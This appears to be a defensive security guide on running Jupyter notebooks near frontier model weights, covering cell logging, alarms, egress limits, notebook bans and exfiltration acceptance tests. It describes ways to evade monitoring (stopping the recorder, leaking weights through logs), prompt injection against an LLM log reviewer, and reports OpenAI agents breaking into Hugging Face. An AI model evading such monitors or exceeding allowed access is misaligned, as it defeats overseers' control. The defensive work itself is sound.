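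Zeek now has built-in WebSocket analysis, which the Zeek 7 announcement lists among the features that users of the 6.0 series gain by upgrading. A Jupyter plug-in could build on this, but Zeek's standard log still leaves out the notebook cells.

The security group has since worked mainly on flaws in Jupyter's own software. A draft charter from Jupyter (2025) covers vulnerability reports, code audits and security tools for the project's repositories. 2i2c's *Report from the Jupyter Security Working Group security tooling sprint* describes tests of vulnerability scanners, which produced many false positives without tuning. In early 2024 Lucas proposed a guide to the evidence an IT department should preserve after a suspected break-in, which would help answer some of the same questions as a log. Neither of Cao's tools appears in these later plans. A team that wants to record cells will probably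 have to build its own system from audit hooks, the server's message interface and the operating system.

### Sixty thousand cells a day

Saved output can take much more log storage than code. As a rough estimate, if 200 researchers each run 300 cells a day with 2 kB of code per cell, the code takes 120 MB a day. Saving up to 50 kB of output per cell could take as much as 3 GB a day.

| Record | Calculation | Per day | Per year of 250 working days |
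|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 200 × 300 | 60,000 | 15 million |
| Code | 60,000 × 2 kB | 120 MB | 30 GB |
| Output, at most | 60,000 × 50 kB | 3 GB | 750 GB |
| System events, if each cell causes 1,000 of 200 bytes | 60,000 × 200 kB | 12 GB | 3 TB |

A few ordinary disks could hold a year of these records. System events take the most space, and the figure of 1,000 per cell could be far too low for cells that import large libraries. The recorder should also save the full size of each cell's output, so that a cell that printed 50 MB doesn't look like one that printed 50 kB.

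At ten seconds a cell, reading one day's code would take 167 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 21 people, so reviewers can read only what an alarm or a random sample selects. Dower still recommends recording as much as possible and filtering it later, because a team often recognises which records matter only after it has found an attack.

If a sealed environment's logs are stored outside it, a hostile cell can print encoded weights, which the recorder will then send out. At 3 GB a day, the 500 GB copy of a one-trillion-parameter model would get out in about 167 days. A thief would still need access to the log store, but the simplest fix is to keep the full records inside the boundary and send out only short alerts, counted against the egress limit.

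### Alarms that people will investigate

Even a rule with a low error rate can produce too many alarms. If it wrongly flags one cell in a thousand, the team gets 60 false alarms a day, which take five hours to review at five minutes each. That is 15,000 false alarms a year, perhaps with one hostile cell among them. Reviewers would probably start closing alerts without reading them.

Rules that look for suspicious words in code are the least dependable, for the same reason that scans of incoming notebooks are. Ordinary research code also downloads files, starts programs and uses `ctypes`. It is more productive to look for events that honest work rarely causes:

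- A process opens a weight file that its project has no approval to use.
- A kernel runs a cell that the Jupyter Server never passed to it, which suggests that someone connected directly.
- A kernel keeps using the GPU after its recorder stops sending.
- A research node sends a large amount of data to a destination it hasn't used before.

The second rule needs two independent recorders, so that an attacker would have to alter both in matching ways. It also needs some preparation, because Jupyter extensions can run code in the kernel that the user didn't type. Dower suggests a similar comparison for imports, where an import event without the usual compile event may mean that someone is avoiding the audit. Ordinary Python reuses saved compiled copies of modules, which would cause constant false alarms, so this comparison works only if the team has disabled those copies, as Dower's sample interpreter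 does.

A language model could read every cell and pass the strangest ones to a person. At about four bytes per token, a day's code is roughly 30 million tokens. Each false alarm would take a reviewer the same five minutes, so the team should measure the model's error rate on past cells before depending on it. A hostile cell could contain instructions aimed at the model, much as Sysdig's planted file made AI-driven attackers repeat a marker. The model should run inside the organisation's boundary and be unable to approve anything.

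### Secrets and privacy in the log

Researchers type passwords into cells and print settings that contain cloud keys, so a complete log will collect working credentials. Network logs can collect them too, because Zeek records requested URLs and some clients put a Jupyter token in the URL. A complete log also contains the code for every experiment, so it may be a better target than any single researcher's account for someone trying to steal a lab's methods.

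Removing secrets before storage reduces this risk but can destroy evidence, since the filter may remove an attacker's command that resembles a password. It is better to encrypt the full record and show reviewers a copy with likely secrets masked. When the filter finds a live credential, the team should replace it, because its owner has already exposed it to everything else in the kernel.

A presentation from Zeek (2025) describes a site that sends system logs to a central store but no longer forwards shell commands because of "associated challenges", and accepts the trade-off. That site was protecting the machines that run its network monitor. The case for full recording is stronger for a kernel that can read frontier weights, while a notebook that handles only public models may need records of only logins, program starts and network connections.

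Cell logs also show how people work, including failed ideas, long pauses and personal notes. Cao wrote that NCSA could keep such data for long periods, but that methods for anonymising and sharing it still needed study. Jupyter leaves decisions about retention and personal data to whoever runs the installation, so the organisation has to make its own rules and explain them to researchers. It should tell them that the log is for investigating security incidents and that managers can't use it to judge performance. Opening one person's cells should require a reason and a second person's approval, and the store should record each search.

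The team may not discover a theft until months later, so code and access records are worth keeping for at least a year. Output takes up more space and is more likely to contain sensitive results, so the team could delete it after a month or two unless an investigation needs it.

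## Choose controls that researchers will keep using, and test them

Recorders and egress limits work only on notebooks that researchers run in the protected environment. If that environment is much slower than an ordinary notebook, some researchers will run their code elsewhere, as users in San Diego did when the secure methods were harder to use than the insecure one. The team needs to learn which delays researchers will tolerate, and then check that its controls stop what they should.

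### What interactive work gives a researcher

A kernel keeps a loaded model in memory, so a researcher can ask the model fifty questions after one ten-minute wait. Each result appears under the code that produced it, and if a plot looks wrong, the researcher can fix one line and rerun one cell. A batch job starts with nothing in memory, writes its results to files and ends, so a mistake in the last line can mean repeating the whole job.

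*NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this pattern in three months of 2021 records from Adobe's AI platform, where each notebook session kept its GPUs for as long as it stayed open. Half of the training tasks took two minutes or less, and 90% took 17 minutes or less. On a Microsoft cluster that mostly ran batch jobs, the median duration was over ten minutes. The median interval between tasks in an Adobe session was five minutes, which fits a cycle of running a test, reading the result and changing the code.

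The GPUs were idle for more than 81% of the time sessions reserved them, and about three-quarters of sessions used theirs at most 5% of the time. Carver and colleagues call the sessions long-running but don't give a typical length. They note that many users leave notebooks idle until the provider reclaims the machine. Their records cover ordinary machine learning on older hardware and omit cells that only draw a plot, so they are a rough guide to research on frontier models.

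### Where a delay does least harm

A researcher who tries a change every five minutes can try 96 in an eight-hour day. If each change also had to wait an hour for a reviewer, the researcher could try about seven, unless they could prepare several at once. A ten-second delay on each of the 96 changes would add up to 16 minutes a day. A five-minute wait at login takes less time because it happens once.

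Work that starts after a cell finishes may not delay the researcher at all. Carver and colleagues built NotebookOS, a notebook system that copies a kernel's state to other servers after the result appears. In their test, 99% of large writes finished within about seven seconds, and the shortest interval between tasks was four minutes. A security team can use the same pause to send system records to the log store. The cell's text must be saved before the cell runs, so that step should take milliseconds.

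In the same test, cells took longest to finish when each one ran in a fresh container, because each had to wait for the container and then for the model and data. An isolated environment should therefore last for a whole session. Carver and colleagues believe even short delays badly affect interactive programming, but they didn't measure how long users would wait before giving up.

NotebookOS gives a kernel GPUs only while a cell is using them, and saved more than 1,187 GPU hours in a 17.5-hour test. It would be a poor choice near frontier weights as it stands, because it keeps three copies of each kernel on separate servers, writes model parameters to shared storage, and gives every container on a server access to all of that server's GPUs. A weight service can avoid much of the same idle GPU time more safely, because many researchers share one loaded model whose weights none of them can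 read directly.

### How Jupyter's developers traded protection for convenience

Researchers aren't the only people who loosen security to make notebooks easier to use. In *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025) studied 8,647 notebooks from GitHub and 1,038 from the data science site Kaggle. To examine the security of the software that runs notebooks, they also collected 40,962 commits (recorded code changes) from 156 repositories belonging to the JupyterHub, Jupyter Server and JupyterLab projects.

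A keyword search reduced these to 400 commits, and a language model matched 323 of them to known types of weakness. Jiang and colleagues removed the many matches that were automatic scan reports and checked the rest by hand, which left 62 security-related commits.

| Type of weakness | Commits |
|---|---|
| A protection that is missing or doesn't work | 19 |
| Improper access control | 17 |
| Poor control of a resource while it is in use | 12 |
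| Failure to follow coding standards | 8 |
| Failure to make untrusted input safe | 4 |
| Poor control of the order in which code runs | 1 |
| Poor handling of errors and unusual conditions | 1 |

Fourteen of the 19 commits in the top row dealt with cross-site request forgery. One access-control fix added a login check to every address in a Jupyter extension, the kind of check that marimo's terminal lacked. Jiang and colleagues also collected 60 published vulnerability reports from 2015 to 2024, and most of the serious ones involved web flaws or access control.

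These counts show what developers worked on, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous each problem was. The keyword search would also miss fixes whose descriptions didn't mention security.

Some of the commits deliberately relaxed a protection to make Jupyter easier to set up. In one, the developers suppressed a warning about missing encryption on single-user servers. That is reasonable on a laptop, or where a proxy in front of the server encrypts the traffic. But on a cluster, an administrator who relies on the warning could miss an unencrypted server. Jiang and colleagues don't count how many commits relaxed protections, so their finding is a reason to check inherited defaults, but it doesn't show how often those defaults are unsafe.

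### Should notebooks be banned near weights?

Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding in the enclaves that hold the most sensitive weights. Nobody can review a cell that a researcher types and runs within seconds. If each job must be reviewed and signed, an attacker has to get the code past another person, and investigators know exactly what ran. The case for a ban is stronger when AI agents write the cells, because they can produce code faster than anyone can read it.

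Banning notebooks may backfire because researchers still have to finish their experiments. If the approved route is too slow, they may start hidden servers or ask for copies of the weights somewhere more convenient. In a sealed environment, a notebook's egress is at least limited and its activity recorded. RAND accepts notebooks in this arrangement at SL3.

Whether a notebook ban causes workarounds depends on how the team enforces it. If the ban is only a written policy and researchers' jobs can still open the weight files, a researcher can start a kernel inside a batch job and connect to it. The team has then lost the monitored notebook without removing access to the weights. If the machines run only signed code, the researcher can't start a private notebook there, so San Diego's experience is weak evidence against that kind of ban.

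An enforced ban puts the pressure on reviewers instead. If 20 researchers each submit ten changes a day and each change takes ten minutes to review, reviewing takes 33 hours a day, more than four people's full-time work. Overloaded reviewers may approve code they haven't read. They may also sign a general tool that accepts any script, which would in effect bring back interactive coding.

Code review doesn't remove the risk either. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine approved operations to leak data, even if each is harmless alone. They suggest checking the order in which operations run, but say it is an open question whether this is feasible for training, debugging-style interpretability work and other expected uses.

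OpenAI's experience is useful evidence, though it concerned code run by AI models, not researchers' notebooks. After its agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company "fairly quickly" restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then assessed each workload separately. A significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delays to its research. A company can impose a broad stop in an emergency, but OpenAI chose containment as the lasting arrangement.

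None of this evidence compares thefts under a ban with thefts under containment. For a team aiming at SL3, sealed notebooks are the better choice for work that can't be done any other way. At SL5, a ban is justified because a single unreviewed cell could help a state-backed insider, but the team should first build the reviewed functions that researchers will need. An unenforced ban is worse than either an enforced ban or sealed notebooks.

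### Three tasks and the delays they add

Controls are easier to choose for a particular task than for research as a whole. The delays below are planning estimates, which a team should replace with its own measurements.

| Task | Where the kernel runs | Delay before the first cell | Delay for each cell | Delay for something new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot evaluation results | Results only, no weights | Under a minute | Almost none | Minutes to hours for another evaluation job |
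| Read activations | Outside a weight service | Under a minute | Seconds for a service request | About a day to review a new function |
| Debug training with full weights | Sealed environment | 30 to 60 minutes | Almost none until the output allowance runs out | Minutes to bring in code or packages |

**Plotting evaluation results.** A researcher wants to know why a new model scores worse on long questions. An evaluation job has already saved each question, answer and score in a folder, and the kernel needs to read only that folder. The researcher can group the scores by length, draw a plot and read the worst answers without access to the model.

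Sending this researcher back to a command line would add no protection. *Interactive High-Performance Visualization for Astronomy and Cosmology* (2025) describes how command-line access prevents users from viewing graphics, and how a Jupyter service at Cineca, the Italian supercomputing centre, makes viewing them easy. The team can allow interactive charts too, provided the Jupyter Server is separate from any server whose kernels can use weights. The researcher loses time only when the saved results can't explain the drop and a new evaluation has to run.

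**Reading activations.** Another researcher suspects that one layer responds differently to true and false statements. The researcher asks a weight service for the layer's average activation on each of 500 prompts. Each average is 10,000 two-byte numbers, so the replies total 10 MB, slightly more than a daily allowance of 9 MB.

The service can instead average the true and false groups and return two lists, which take 40 kB. The researcher keeps them in the kernel and can compare them in many ways without another request. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this kind of aggregation before data leaves an enclave. This may be quicker than using a private notebook with the weights, because the service has already loaded the model.

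Work slows down when a researcher needs a calculation that the service doesn't offer. The researcher should develop it on a small public model while waiting for review. If several people ask for similar functions, the team should build one with adjustable settings, but those settings must not let a caller submit arbitrary code.

**Debugging a training run.** A run on a one-trillion-parameter model fails when its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, becomes invalid. The researcher should first run the same code on a small model outside the sealed environment. If the fault doesn't appear there, a reviewed diagnostic job can reload the last good checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) and report the size of the gradients in each layer, which is only 100 numbers per training step for a 100-layer model.

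If those numbers don't explain the failure, the researcher may need to inspect the full weights. Two people approve a sealed session for that checkpoint. The checkpoint could take up 10 TB because it includes the optimiser's records of past gradients as well as the weights. Loading it at 20 GB a second would take more than eight minutes. After that, cells run at normal speed, but the researcher has to print summaries rather than whole matrices.

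Waiting for approval could be the most expensive part. If the failed run holds 5,000 GPUs that cost $2 an hour each, every hour of waiting wastes $10,000. The team should have approvers on call and an environment already prepared, so that following the security controls doesn't leave the cluster idle. In an SL5 enclave, the researcher could use only diagnostic jobs, so the team should have a good set of them before the run starts.

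### Turn a useful notebook into a reviewed script

Once an experiment works, it should stop depending on a notebook. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (Siddik, Li and Bezemer, 2025) cites research in which about 36% of notebooks on GitHub had been run out of order. A script that copies such a notebook's cells from top to bottom may fail or, worse, give a different answer.

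Kernel memory can hide errors in a notebook. Jiang and colleagues describe a notebook whose author renamed a function but left the old name in one cell. That cell kept working because the old function was still in memory, but it would fail in a fresh kernel.

1. The researcher restarts the kernel and runs the notebook from the top on a small model, then fixes whatever fails.
2. The researcher exports the code as a script and moves file paths, model names and other choices into a short list of settings.
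3. The researcher removes package-installation commands and records the exact versions the script needs.
4. A reviewer reads the script and checks which files it opens, what it sends out and how large its results can be.
5. The job system tests the approved script with dummy weights of the same shape.
6. The reviewer signs the script, and later runs may change only the listed settings.

The reviewer should compare scripts rather than notebook files, which also store output. Jiang and colleagues point out that redrawing one image can make thousands of lines appear to change. They also found that incorrect paths and library versions were among the most common notebook bugs, and the dummy run exposes both by moving the code to another machine. Siddik and colleagues found that testing and refactoring tools for notebooks were underdeveloped, so researchers should expect to do some of this work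 by hand, but only for code that will run again or needs access to weights.

### Exceptions that expire

Some urgent work will not fit the approved arrangements. An exception should name one person, one model, the reason and an end time, and a second person should approve it. Time limits are established practice. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes AccessManager, a tool OpenAI used in 2024 to give researchers only the access they needed, for a limited period.

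An eight-hour limit on access would suit most debugging. In Carver and colleagues' records, 99% of training tasks finished within about three hours. The researcher should get a warning an hour before the limit and a way to save work inside the sealed environment. When time runs out, the system has to stop the kernel as well as withdraw the file permission.

If people keep renewing the same exception for temporary access, the team should find out which function or diagnostic job is missing and build it. Otherwise, the temporary access gradually becomes permanent.

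### An acceptance test

A tool such as jupysec can check settings, but correct settings don't prove that the whole system blocks an attack. The team should run the five tests below before it allows real weights near notebooks. The testers need written permission, separate test accounts and a file of random bytes the same size as the useful part of the model. Random bytes barely compress, so compression won't make a leak look smaller than it is.

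| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Send requests with no login to the page, files, kernels, terminals and extensions | The server refuses every request, except for pages such as the login form | Any request returns private data, opens a terminal or reaches a kernel |
| From one test account, try to use or listen to another account's kernel | Every attempt fails, on the same node and from other nodes | The tester can send code or read any of the kernel's messages |
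| Open, then run, a harmless notebook that imitates a hostile one | Opening it causes no action; when run, it can't reach dummy credentials or outside addresses | A script acts on opening, or a cell reaches either target |
| Try to move 100 GB of dummy weights out | The transfer stops at the allowance and raises an alarm | More data leaves, or nobody receives the alarm |
| Reconstruct a test session from logs alone | A second person identifies the user, cells, files and data sent | A cell is missing, the user is wrong, or nobody notices a gap |

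The login test should include a cookie from before a password change and a token for someone else's server. A redirect to the login page counts as a refusal if it contains no private data. For the kernel test, the second account should run a cell that prints a distinctive phrase. If the first account can read that phrase, the system has failed, even if that account can't send any code.

The notebook test has two parts because opening a notebook and running it carry different risks. The saved output should contain a script that tries to contact a test address, and one cell should try to read a dummy password and contact the same address. The tester should open the notebook the way a researcher would open one from a colleague. The test also fails if staff can easily open the notebook on the main server instead.

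In the transfer test, the tester should try every route out, including notebook output, downloads, package requests and the fast network. If each researcher is allowed 9 MB a day, the tester should be able to move no more than 9 MB a day out of one account by all routes combined. The tester should then use two accounts together to check the group limit.

Thiergart and colleagues want the physical bandwidth limit to hold even when detection fails, so the team should repeat the test with the alarms off, and also time the response with them on. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring of AI models detects a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. At 100 kB a second, an hour's delay would let 360 MB leak out, a tiny part of a large model but more than enough for its source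 code.

To test logging, the tester should follow a script that the investigator hasn't seen. The tester might run a cell, rewrite it, import a module that opens the dummy weights, and delete the notebook. The investigator then has one working day to list the events in order. Halfway through the script, the tester should also stop the recorder that runs inside the kernel, and the team passes only if an alarm reports the gap.

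If the system fails the login, kernel or transfer test, the team should keep real weights off it until they fix the fault and the system passes. The team should repeat the relevant tests after every software update or network change, and run all five at least every three months. People who didn't build the system should run some of the tests. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard calls for audits of a sample of controls and periodic tests by independent experts. OpenAI is investing in using its own models to test its boundaries continuously.

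### Measure the burden on researchers

A system that blocks everyone would pass most of the acceptance test. On the same day, researchers who didn't help to build it should therefore try the three tasks above, and the team should record how long each takes and where people get stuck. It should collect the same figures for two weeks before introducing a control, so that it has something to compare them with. These measures are the most useful:

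- The time from login to the first working cell, and from running a cell to seeing its result. The team should look at the slowest 5% as well as the median.
- The time people wait for approvals, including nights and weekends.
- The number of times a control blocks legitimate work or stops a kernel that someone still needs.
- The number of exceptions, and how many people renew.
- The number of unregistered notebook servers that scans find.

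The last figure can be a sign of workarounds. If it rises after the team shortens login sessions or tightens an output limit, the new control may have made the cluster less safe. A drop in the use of official notebooks can also be a sign of workarounds, but people may just be writing more scripts, so the team should ask them. Asking researchers a few questions each month will also uncover problems that the system can't record, such as an experiment that someone never tried because getting access seemed too much trouble.

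If 30 researchers each lose 20 minutes a day to small delays, the group loses ten hours. The team can compare that with what it would take to remove the delays, perhaps by adding a function to the weight service or keeping a sealed environment ready. Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

The team should publish these figures to the researchers and act on the worst one first, because researchers who see the system improve have less reason to build their own. If approval for sealed sessions takes three hours, adding an approver will help more than speeding up the login page.
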